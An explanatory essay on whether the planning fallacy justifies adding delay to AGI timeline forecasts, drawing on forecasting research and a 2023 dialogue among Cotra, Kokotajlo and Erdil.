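# Does the Planning Fallacy Justify Longer AGI Timelines?

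## What are the planning fallacy and an AGI timeline?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own planned task will take, even when similar past tasks ran late. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches skilled humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive. Some forecasters argue that because people who build railways, software and opera houses usually finish late, anyone who expects AGI by a certain year should expect it some years later. Others reply that AI has often reached milestones sooner than experts predicted, so moving forecasts later may make them less accurate.

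Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), though most later writers cite the version published in 1979. They had noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error also appeared when forecasters were penalized for guessing too low, so Kahneman and Tversky looked for a cause in how people make estimates. A planner thinks through the steps of the job. A building opens on time only if every delivery arrives, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each of these is likely enough on its own, but people estimating intuitively don't multiply the probabilities together. With ten independent hazards of 10% each, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

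Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the error on a task that mattered to the people doing it. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the final semester of an honours thesis course. Each student predicted when they would submit their thesis, then gave a best-case date, which assumed the work would go as smoothly as possible, and a worst-case date, which assumed it would go as badly as possible. The course coordinator later recorded the actual submission dates.

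| | Average days after the phone call | Students who submitted within their predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

The delay factor is actual time divided by forecast time, which here is about 1.6 for the students' best guesses. The true figure was higher, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished their theses two semesters after the call. The best guesses were also within a week of the best-case forecasts, as if the students had expected almost nothing to go wrong.

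Two other results from the same study bear more directly on AGI. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer tended to do so, and the error was mostly a shift in one direction. The worst-case dates were much less biased than the best guesses but no more accurate, missing by 23.2 days on average against 22.6. The extra pessimism improved some forecasts and made others too late. Thirty-seven theses are a small sample, but the underestimation is well established. *Backward planning*, a later experimental paper, draws on literature that covers personal, academic and work tasks.

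### The inside view, the outside view and the standard correction

The usual remedy comes from an embarrassing experience of Kahneman's. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recounts assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average, yet the estimate he had written minutes earlier was in the same range as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

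The written estimates took the inside view, a forecast based on the details and steps of the particular case. Fox's recollection supplied the outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster counts as similar enough to supply a base rate. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the more general ground that a team cannot foresee its particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems, but other teams' records already reflect the effects of such events.

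Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin to a forecast is rarely enough, because the first number acts as an anchor and the padded number stays too close to it. Hofstadter's law is a humorous version of this idea. It holds that things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined it in 1979 about an AI forecast. People used to predict that a computer would be world chess champion in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.) The law is useless as a working rule because it doesn't specify how much time to add, so someone who followed it literally would never have a reason to stop adding more.

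A reference class does give a place to stop. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the method for large infrastructure projects in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison; finds the distribution of outcomes in that class; and places the new project within it. Kahneman and Tversky's longer procedure includes a formula for the adjustment:

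corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions of this type and actual outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and ρ, estimated from the publisher's record, is about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If the publisher's impressions had no predictive value, ρ would be zero and the estimate for every book would be the class average. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of plausible outcomes should be as wide as the class's own range times √(1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.4, the range keeps 92% of its width, so a moderately informative story about a project reduces uncertainty very little.

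Kahneman and Tversky offered these ideas as suggestions for better practice that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. Flyvbjerg reports that in 2004 the British Treasury and Department for Transport decided to use a version of them, based on reference classes, to appraise large transport projects. The weak point is the choice of class, because any case belongs to many classes with different records. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice gets harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent.

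### A timeline is a distribution

The students each gave a date. A serious AGI forecast is a probability distribution over dates, and when someone boils it down to one year, the choice of summary can move the answer by a decade. Take an invented forecaster who spreads the chances like this:

| Years from now | Chance of arrival then | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 45% |
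| 6 | 15% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 75% |
| 20 | 15% | 90% |
| 50 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely date, is two years away. The median, the date with a 50% chance of earlier arrival, is six years away. The mean, which weights every date by its probability, is 11.7 years away. Changing the last row from 50 years to 200 raises the mean to 26.7 years but doesn't change the mode or the median. If a forecast includes any chance that AGI never arrives, its mean isn't finite, which is one good reason to quote medians.

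Real timelines have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a timeline by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its central 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Confusing these summaries can make an unbiased forecast look biased. Suppose the forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated and tells a journalist "two years", meaning the mode. There is a 75% chance that AGI will come later than that, which would look like the planning fallacy even though the forecaster made no error. Comparing different summaries can also make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't. When newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its predictions, the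 group explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several of the articles had compared an old mode with newer median-based figures.

### Which event, and which kind of delay

An AGI timeline also needs to specify which event it dates, since forecasters use the same few words for different events. The date could be when AGI becomes technically feasible (a well-funded team could build it), when it exists inside a company, when the company releases it to the public, or when it is widely used and does much of the work that people now do. Years could separate the first of these events from the last.

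The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this milestone at the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point before anyone outside it has seen the system. Current models can also be in use inside a company before release. Anthropic was using its model Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, six weeks before releasing it on 7 April.

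Ord also quotes forecasts for events further along the sequence. A 2023 forecast question about AI "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs" concerns ability. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which sounds much more like use. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That is eight years later than Kokotajlo's 2030 for AI as good as top experts, partly because they disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events. Mixing up events also distorts how forecasts are scored, since a prediction about a company's internal systems can come true on time but seem late to a scorer who waits for a product launch.

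The reason AGI arrives late also matters. People prone to the planning fallacy tend to leave out unplanned delays, such as failed training runs, late chips, and methods that work on small models but not on large ones. If a government halts AI development or a company withholds a finished system, the delay is deliberate, and AGI arrives later than forecast even though nobody misjudged how long the work takes. Some delays are partly unplanned and partly deliberate, as when a company postpones a release because its engineers found a safety problem they had not expected.

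Dishonest dates should also be distinguished from the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg separates optimism, in which planners deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval and money. A founder who names an early year for AGI to raise funds may privately hold a realistic forecast. In that case, correcting the stated date for the planning fallacy would treat a deliberate misstatement as an honest error.

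Forecasters have not always said which delays they include. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that its published materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors were explicitly assuming the opposite. Its forecasts are now conditional on work going as fast as is technically feasible. To get a calendar date from them, a reader has to add a separate estimate of how much governments and companies will choose to slow down. Adding that estimate may well be sensible, but the planning fallacy doesn't justify it.

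That leaves the narrower question of unplanned delay, and whether an AGI forecast is the kind of estimate that the planning fallacy distorts. An AGI forecast differs from a student's prediction of when they will finish a thesis in two ways. First, the forecaster is often an outsider, and Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but observers did not underestimate how long someone else's would. Second, nobody has completed an AGI project before, so there are no finished ones to compare it with. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a prediction for which a forecaster has little or no such record. However, people at AI companies are trying to build AGI, their plans can slip like anyone else's, and outsiders rely on what they say.

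## How does the argument for adding delay to AGI forecasts run?

Three forecasters argued about this in a written dialogue that Oliver Habryka hosted in November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had drafted a report estimating when there will be enough computing power for AGI. Kokotajlo was then working at OpenAI, and Erdil at Epoch AI. Habryka asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

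Cotra found Kokotajlo's scenario sensible but gave it about half the probability that he did. She told him that his "whole timetable leaves little room for Hofstadter's law". Erdil answered that the same was true of his disagreement with Cotra, whose timetable looked too tight to him. (Habryka's summary credits the original charge to Erdil, but Cotra wrote it.) Neither of them set the argument out in steps. In full it needs four premises:

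1. People who forecast how long a hard project will take usually expect it to finish too early, even when they try to allow for delay. *All three accept this.*
2. AGI forecasts are open to the same error. *Kokotajlo disputes this for forecasts that extend a trend.*
3. The forecaster has not already allowed enough for delay. *Kokotajlo disputes this for his own forecast, and Cotra doubts it for forecasts of around twenty years.*
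4. The missing allowance grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. *Kokotajlo disputes this too.*

Therefore the forecaster should multiply the time remaining by some number above 1.

Someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth still moves their AGI forecast later, but by a fixed number of years. Erdil, who argued for the most delay, disputes an assumption on Kokotajlo's side that more computing power and better algorithms will lead to AGI without some further obstacle nobody has yet identified. He does not dispute any of the four premises.

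### The evidence that Cotra and Erdil offered

Cotra argued partly from her own forecasting record. She had expected useful products built on language models sooner than they arrived, and the products of 2023 were about as good as those she had pictured for 2021. She compared this with self-driving cars. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or adversarial situations, but handling those situations took bigger models and a lot more engineering. She suspected that Kokotajlo was taking the inside view and assuming that anything he could see how to build was only a few years away.

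Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He had assumed that if a fast route to AGI existed, at least one company would pursue it energetically, and he now thought he had been wrong. "I fell for the planning fallacy," he wrote, and he also blamed too much faith in efficient markets. But he thought correcting this mistake added a few years of delay and didn't explain most of his disagreement with Cotra.

Erdil's case was more general. All three took seriously a model that predicts AGI from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would say such a model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of the model, his forecast would have been close to Cotra's. If it was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to much longer waits. He gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than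 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

Erdil's 40 years comes from mixing a forecast like Cotra's 13 years with a much later one, not from adding a margin for delay to hers. Much of the gap between them would remain even if nobody knew about the planning fallacy. Some of the disagreement was also about policy, because the three made different allowances for deliberate delay. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would slow things down by no more than a year, while Cotra included regulation and public-relations worries in a long tail of reasons for slowness.

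### Multiply the wait, or add three years?

Kokotajlo suggested that he and the other two were applying Hofstadter's law differently. They seemed to treat it as a multiplier that could matter over decades, while he thought of it as "add three years". Erdil agreed with that description. He would multiply when making any timeline longer, he said, unless he had a strong reason specific to the field for adding a constant. Here is what each rule does to their medians, using a multiplier of two for illustration:

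| | Median in 2023 | Doubled | With three years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 8 years | 7 years |
| Cotra | 13 years | 26 years | 16 years |
| Erdil | 40 years | 80 years | 43 years |

For Kokotajlo's forecast the choice hardly matters. For Cotra's it is worth a decade, and for Erdil's 37 years. (Erdil wasn't proposing to double his own median, which already reflected his doubts.)

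Whether to multiply or add a constant depends on where the delay comes from. If every stage of the work overruns by the same proportion, a longer project overruns by more years, so multiplying is correct. If most of the delay comes at the end, when engineers get a capable but erratic model to do a job reliably, that stage might take three extra years whether it starts in 2025 or 2040, so adding a constant would be better. Kokotajlo's view was closer to the second case. He also expected the last stage to go faster inside AI companies than in the wider economy, because AI able to do an engineer's job could do much of the tedious work of fixing its own deployment.

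One long-range case in the dialogue favours multiplying a forecast's length over adding a fixed number of years. Erdil understood, though only second-hand, that the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by around 2010. If AI reached that level in 2037, roughly Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22, a delay factor of 2.2. Adding three years in 1988 would have barely helped. Cotra still thought Moravec looked very good, because he had expected AI to become interesting once computers were powerful enough. The case is also awkward for Kokotajlo, because a forecast based on growing computing power is closer to a trend than to a project plan.

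Even so, the planning fallacy can't justify lengthening a forecast from 4 years to 40, which would take a delay factor of 10. The delay factor was about 1.6 for the thesis students and about 4 for Kahneman's textbook team. Getting from Kokotajlo's median to Cotra's takes a factor of 3.25, which is high but within the range of those examples. Kokotajlo later told a reader that the fallacy might justify doubling or tripling the time that a plan needs, but not multiplying it by ten.

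### Kokotajlo's reply: steps and trends

Kokotajlo objected mainly to the second premise. He argued that the planning fallacy applies when a forecaster imagines a series of steps and estimates how long they will take, but not when the forecaster extends a trend. For example, nobody projecting Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, halves its slope from today onwards to allow for Hofstadter's law.

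Suppose AGI requires some measured quantity to grow 256-fold, and the quantity has been doubling every year. Since 256 is 2⁸, the forecast is eight years. A forecaster who doubles the wait to sixteen years, but still thinks 256-fold growth is enough, must assume that future doublings will take two years on average. The past record gives no reason to expect that slowdown, because the one-year doubling time already includes any delays from strikes, failed experiments and late deliveries.

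AGI could also take sixteen years if it actually requires 65,536-fold (2¹⁶) growth. The trend could then continue exactly as before, and the forecast would still be eight years too early. A trend line doesn't show how much growth AGI requires, so forecasters have to estimate that separately, and their estimate can be too optimistic.

Kokotajlo described his forecast as a portfolio of scenarios. He accepted that the planning fallacy applied fully to the earliest ones, in which AI companies already had the main ingredients of AGI and needed only to put them together. The scenarios five or more years out relied on trends in what AI could do. He could "quite easily" picture AGI in 2025, two years after the dialogue, but because things take longer than he expects, he doubled the two years to four, which gave 2027. He was willing to add a few more years if someone showed that he had corrected too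 little. He thought it very implausible that he should add fifteen, which would have meant a delay factor of 4.75 on a forecast he had already adjusted.

One reader accepted the distinction between trends and plans but still thought that Kokotajlo's early scenarios needed a bigger correction. The reader argued that language models had improved quickly because developers had enormous amounts of text to train them on, and that there was no comparable supply of data for tasks that take days or weeks or for complicated debugging. Developers would therefore have to find new techniques, refine them and turn them into products, which was a lot to do in four years. Both sides now agreed that plans, unlike trends, need an automatic correction. Their remaining disagreement was about how difficult this particular plan was, which can't be settled by a general rule that projects run late.

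### One forecast, four adjustments

The argument so far contains three ways to correct a forecast: multiply every predicted wait by the same factor, add a constant to every wait, or delay only the scenarios that depend on a plan. A fourth is to widen the forecast in both directions. To compare them, suppose a forecaster considers five scenarios equally likely, with AGI arriving in 2, 4, 6, 10 or 20 years. The 2- and 4-year scenarios come from imagining the remaining steps, and the other three come from trends.

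| Adjustment | Years to AGI in the five scenarios | Median | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 10, 20 | 6 years | 20% | 80% |
| Double everything | 4, 8, 12, 20, 40 | 12 years | 0% | 40% |
| Add three years | 5, 7, 9, 13, 23 | 9 years | 0% | 60% |
| Double the two short scenarios | 4, 8, 6, 10, 20 | 8 years | 0% | 80% |
| Widen both ways | 1, 3, 6, 15, 40 | 6 years | 40% | 60% |

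The zeros appear because the example uses only five scenarios, and a smooth distribution would leave some chance of very early arrival. The adjustments would still have different effects. Doubling the time in every scenario halves the chance of AGI within ten years, while doubling it only in the short scenarios moves the median two years later but leaves that chance unchanged. Kokotajlo said he had made this second adjustment, which explains how he could accept Hofstadter's law and still expect AGI within a decade.

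Widening the forecast leaves the median where it was and doubles the chance of arrival within three years. Someone who says "I'm very uncertain, so I'll add a few years" has therefore confused widening a forecast with moving it later. Uncertainty is a reason to widen it, but moving every date later requires a reason to think the original forecast was biased toward early dates.

### Unknown blockers and unknown accelerants

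Another reader had noticed people adding fudge factors to their timelines for "unknown unknowns". Kokotajlo replied that unknown unknowns aren't the planning fallacy. There may be both obstacles and shortcuts to AGI that nobody has thought of, so a forecaster should put more probability on both early and late dates. Many people add probability only to late dates, which he called a huge mistake.

The reader had worked on civil engineering projects and consumer products, where most surprises had been obstacles. But in computer chips and solar panels, surprises seemed to help about as often as they hurt, or even more often. Kokotajlo attributed the difference to how people forecast rather than to the field itself, since engineers forecast a bridge from a plan and chips from a trend.

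Surprises mostly seem to delay plans rather than trends. A plan lists the steps its author knows about, so a surprise usually adds a step or lengthens one, and only unusual luck lets anyone skip several. A trend in the cost of solar panels already reflects decades of obstacles and breakthroughs, so it will roughly continue if future surprises are of the usual size. But a trend can slow when it depends on something that can't continue. Cotra pointed out that AI companies had been spending little on training relative to what they could afford, so they could increase computing power quickly just by paying more. She expected the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would require new data centres and chip factories, and she expected progress to slow. She gave AI able to do 99% of remote jobs about a 25% chance of arriving before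 then. The expected slowdown is a specific reason to forecast later dates, and a forecaster can include it without appealing to unknown unknowns.

Cotra also replied to the idea that uncertainty works in both directions. She said that when the question is whether AGI is four years away or more, doubt on almost any point pushes the answer towards "more", and "there's little room for it to push in the other direction". Erdil asked why the same wasn't true of twenty years. Cotra said it wouldn't be crazy to think so, but that history has many more examples of big, difficult changes to a whole society over twenty years than over four.

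Her answer to Erdil is stronger than the original remark. The long late tail of a timeline affects the average date but needn't affect the chance of arrival within four years. The forecaster's starting point does affect that chance. Most four-year periods contain no transformation of this size, so a person who stops trusting the detailed case for AGI within four years should move back towards a low probability. The same person should lower a twenty-year forecast by less. This is a reference-class argument, and it would hold even if nobody were biased towards optimism.

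### An earlier case for long timelines

Before the dialogue, Matthew Barnett, who later worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, had given three reasons to expect a long wait for AI that transforms the economy. He argued that new technologies take a long time to spread, that people overestimate how general AI systems' abilities are, and that regulation would slow AI down, as he thought it had slowed nuclear power. He found it difficult to see how such AI could arrive within 50 years, and argued that these effects would add a few decades to the wait even under some of the more optimistic assumptions in Cotra's report.

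A critic replied that the argument proved too much because it applied equally well to smartphones and reusable rockets. Somebody could also have made it about AI 40 years earlier, and the same 50-year forecast would now have only ten years left. The reasons supported expecting a delay but didn't establish its length. Another reader, who broadly agreed with Barnett on regulation and the slow spread of technology, added only about five years to account for these.

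Barnett's defence concerns the third premise. He said that current forecasts didn't account for these effects, and that he had deliberately left out the usual outside-view argument because forecasters had heard it many times and had probably already included it. Anyone adding delay to a forecast needs to check whether it's already included, to avoid counting it twice. But two of his three reasons concern how fast people adopt AI or how strictly governments control it. Slow adoption or strict regulation could postpone an economic transformation by decades but have little effect on when a company first builds AGI. Other critics made this point at the time, noting that most of the development would consist of writing and testing code inside research departments, where regulation has less reach.

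Barnett later moved towards shorter timelines. In an Epoch AI podcast debate with Erdil, he said he expected AI to push American economic growth above 5% a year in roughly 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this to take 30 years or more.

### Where the participants stand in late 2026

Erdil has also shortened his timeline. In the dialogue, he guessed that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that individual AI companies might be earning about $30 billion a year in ten. In early 2025, a commenter on the dialogue calculated that OpenAI would reach that revenue in 2026 if its growth continued. Erdil replied that the revenue point had particularly struck him, and cut his median for remote work from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because AI had improved at staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently only about as fast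 as he had expected. The opening segment of his appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast was still titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated again in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts this above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. In 2023, Erdil gave a 6% chance of AGI by 2027 and Kokotajlo gave 50%. These forecasts are for different events, but the gap has narrowed, mostly because Erdil changed his estimate.

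Kokotajlo's imagined steps did run somewhat late. During the dialogue, he sketched a scenario in which millions of people treat AI agents as co-workers by the third quarter of 2025 and superintelligence arrives a year later. He later stressed that this was not his median forecast. In retrospect, he judged that the world had roughly reached the co-worker stage a few months late, except that the models still couldn't learn continuously from experience. Superintelligence did not arrive in the third quarter of 2026. A delay of a few months on a lead time of nearly two years is much smaller than the doubling he had applied, but the hardest steps have not happened yet.

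Cotra reported in early 2025 that her timelines had become substantially shorter. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it looked as if this would take half as long. She had again been too optimistic about everyday products, such as an agent that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it. She described her timelines as similar to those of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who placed himself halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's on a geometric scale. For medians of 13 and 4 years, that is √(13 × 4), or about seven years. More recently, she told the interviewer Rob Wiblin there is a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers,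 which is compatible with a wide range of medians for AGI.

Patel, an interviewer, had long doubted whether AI systems could learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term", arguing that companies wouldn't need to train skills into their models one at a time if they were close to building something that learned as people do. Earlier in 2026 Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's view changed because of progress in fields where a computer can check the answers and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive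 self-improvement* (2026), a commenter who uses AI at work every day objects that it performs nowhere near this well, and Patel still agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has shifted in perhaps the most telling way. In 2023 Cotra named him as someone who put more weight than she or Kokotajlo did on things being "hard and annoying" and taking a long time. Three years later, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

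These forecasters read and talk to one another, so their changes of opinion are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. AGI also hasn't arrived yet, so we can't check whose forecasts were accurate. The changes are still evidence against premise 4 as a rule for every forecast. Doubling Erdil's 2023 forecast of 40 years would have given a date after 2100, more than sixty years later than his current median.

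## When does an AI forecast resemble a project schedule, and when a trend?

Kokotajlo distinguishes imagining steps from extending a trend, but most AI forecasts do some of each. Five features separate a project schedule from a trend, and an AGI forecast can resemble a schedule in one and a trend in another.

| Feature | Project schedule | Trend | Typical AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | The people doing the work | Usually someone watching the field | Both, and the watchers read the builders' plans |
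| What they forecast | One fixed deliverable | Whatever level the field reaches | A fixed level of ability, by any method |
| How they estimate | By adding up steps | By extending a measured series | By extending a series to a threshold that someone has to guess |
| What has to go right | Every step | Any one of several routes | Several routes, perhaps with a shared bottleneck |
| Past delays | Missing unless the planner adds them | Already in the data | In the data for the measured part only |

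The builders of an opera house have committed to one particular building, so a late roof delays it. In a research field, one team may give up on a method while another succeeds with a different one, and an observer who tracks the field's best result may see no interruption. AGI forecasts fall between a project schedule and a trend, because forecasters fix the level of ability in advance but accept any company or method that reaches it.

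The odds depend heavily on whether every step must succeed or only one of several routes. Suppose a project has four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If instead a field has four independent routes to the same result, each with only a 30% chance of working in time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In the dialogue that Habryka published as *AI Timelines*, Cotra made a related point to Erdil. Reaching AGI through more computing power could mean building agents from language models, simulating evolution, or something messier in between, so she thought the idea deserved more weight than a single method would. But real routes are less independent than those in the example, since they all need chips and could all fail for the same reason.

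### Delays that a trend already contains

The most important of the five features is whether the data already include past delays, because that determines whether the forecaster still needs to correct for them. An outsider who adds up imagined steps can fully commit the planning fallacy, which an insider can avoid by extending a trend line.

Suppose a company's AI systems double their score on some measure with each generation. The managers plan six months for each generation, but failed training runs, late chips and abandoned ideas stretch the work to twelve. Reaching the company's goal will take eight more doublings.

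| Method | Time per doubling | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The managers' plan | 6 months | 4 years |
| The plan, multiplied by a delay factor of 2 | 12 months | 8 years |
| The past trend | 12 months | 8 years |
| The trend, multiplied by a delay factor of 2 | 24 months | 16 years |

The corrected plan and the uncorrected trend agree because both include delays from failed runs, late chips and abandoned ideas. Doubling the trend forecast as well would count those delays twice.

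This protection covers only the delays that occurred in the years measured, and only if they occurred at something like their normal rate. A line drawn through three successful launches in eighteen months leaves out the year when nothing works. A line from a period when companies could buy all the chips they could pay for leaves out the wait for new chip factories. In both cases the forecaster should estimate the particular delay that is missing. Multiplying the whole forecast by a factor from construction projects would correct for the wrong thing. (Trends also go wrong for purely statistical reasons, which have nothing to do with optimism about plans.)

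### Do outsiders also underestimate?

Many AGI forecasters aren't building AGI themselves, so it matters whether people are also too optimistic about other people's work. Buehler and colleagues tested this in the last of their five studies. They had already asked students to predict when they would finish a one-hour computer tutorial that was due within one or two weeks. They then asked 123 other students to predict when 41 of the original group would finish, with three observers for each person.

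Every observer saw the deadline and the person's own prediction. A third also saw the thoughts the person had written down while predicting, a third saw how close to the deadline the person remembered finishing similar work, and a third saw both.

| | Average days |
|---|---|
| The students' own predictions | 5.5 |
| Actual completion | 6.8 |
| Observers who saw the student's thoughts | 8.0 |
| Observers who saw the student's past record | 8.8 |
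| Observers who saw both | 8.7 |

The observers were too pessimistic, whereas the students had been too optimistic. The observers' forecasts missed by an average of 2.7 days in either direction, compared with 1.8 for the students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even the observers who saw no past record were too pessimistic. About 59% of them wrote about possible problems, compared with 10% of the students when predicting their own work.

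The students' past record was misleading because they recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues therefore expected observers to guess too low, rather than too high, whenever a task runs later than the person's earlier tasks did. An AGI forecaster who relies on past progress could also guess too low if the last stretch turns out to be unusually hard.

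The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim for outsiders in the essay *Planning Fallacy*, writing that experienced ones are often "much less optimistic and much more accurate" than the people doing the work. The tutorial study supports the claim about optimism but not the one about accuracy.

Later research is even more mixed. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reviews a study in which people predicted how long it would take to build a computer stand. Their predictions for themselves were no more biased and no less accurate than predictions for the average person. In a study of voicemail tasks, highly experienced observers were more optimistic about novices than the novices were about themselves. Moderately experienced observers did better, perhaps because they still remembered what had been hard to learn. Several studies of software development found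 that people predicted their own work more accurately than other people's and were no more optimistic about it.

Outsiders seem to be better at judging uncertainty. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software developers could look up how accurate their past estimates had been, yet remained strongly overconfident about their new ones. Other developers with the same information gave much more realistic assessments. For AGI, that would be a reason to let outsiders decide how wide a forecast's range should be, even when insiders know more about the work.

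None of this supports a standard correction to outsiders' forecasts. The students' delay factor on the tutorial was 6.8 ÷ 5.5, or 1.24. Multiplying the observers' average prediction of 8.5 days by that factor gives 10.5 days for a task that took 6.8. But a one-hour tutorial with a firm deadline is very different from developing AGI, and AGI forecasters are rarely pure outsiders. Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI when he gave his four-year median, and forecasters elsewhere read the companies' announcements and talk to their staff. The tutorial observers' predictions also tracked the students' own, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.65, so someone who starts from a company's date and adds a little may share most of the company's optimism.

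### Which past cases count as similar?

The obvious comparison for Kahneman's textbook team was other teams writing a new curriculum. AGI has several possible comparisons, which lead to different forecasts. Nothing about an event itself shows which class to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so the two classes lead to opposite conclusions about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

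The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every leading interpretation of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster can't escape it by saying that a 30% chance is only a personal opinion, because the opinion still depends on which facts about the case the forecaster takes into account. Hájek concluded that the basic kind of probability is conditional, meaning the chance of something given a description of the situation. For AGI, the description can decide the result. Here is what four comparisons would do to a forecast of eight years:

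| Compared with | What AGI has in common with it | An important difference | Illustrative delay factor | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fusion | A goal that demands hard engineering even after the science works | AI companies sell useful products on the way | 3 | 24 years |
| Self-driving cars | Learned software that has to cope with rare situations | Most mistakes in AI research don't endanger people on the road | 2 | 16 years |
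| Moore's law | Sustained growth under heavy investment | Transistor counts have no finish line | 1 | 8 years |
| Solar power | Large investment and repeated improvements to a product already on sale | A cheaper panel does the same job, while AGI has to do new ones | 0.8 | 6.4 years |

The delay factors are invented, but their order fits the reputations of the four technologies. Choosing fusion instead of solar power changes the answer by more than 17 years, far more than most forecasters would move their dates after reading a new piece of evidence about AI.

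A trend can turn into a project when its next advance depends on a single machine. In fusion, the best values of the triple product (a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its energy) rose steeply from the 1960s to the 1990s. They then levelled off for the main type of reactor, partly because the next large advance depended on ITER, an international machine that has run many years late. Chip factories and new manufacturing processes have often been late too, but there were enough of them that transistor counts kept growing. AI progress could also turn into a project if it came to depend on one enormous data centre or one particular discovery.

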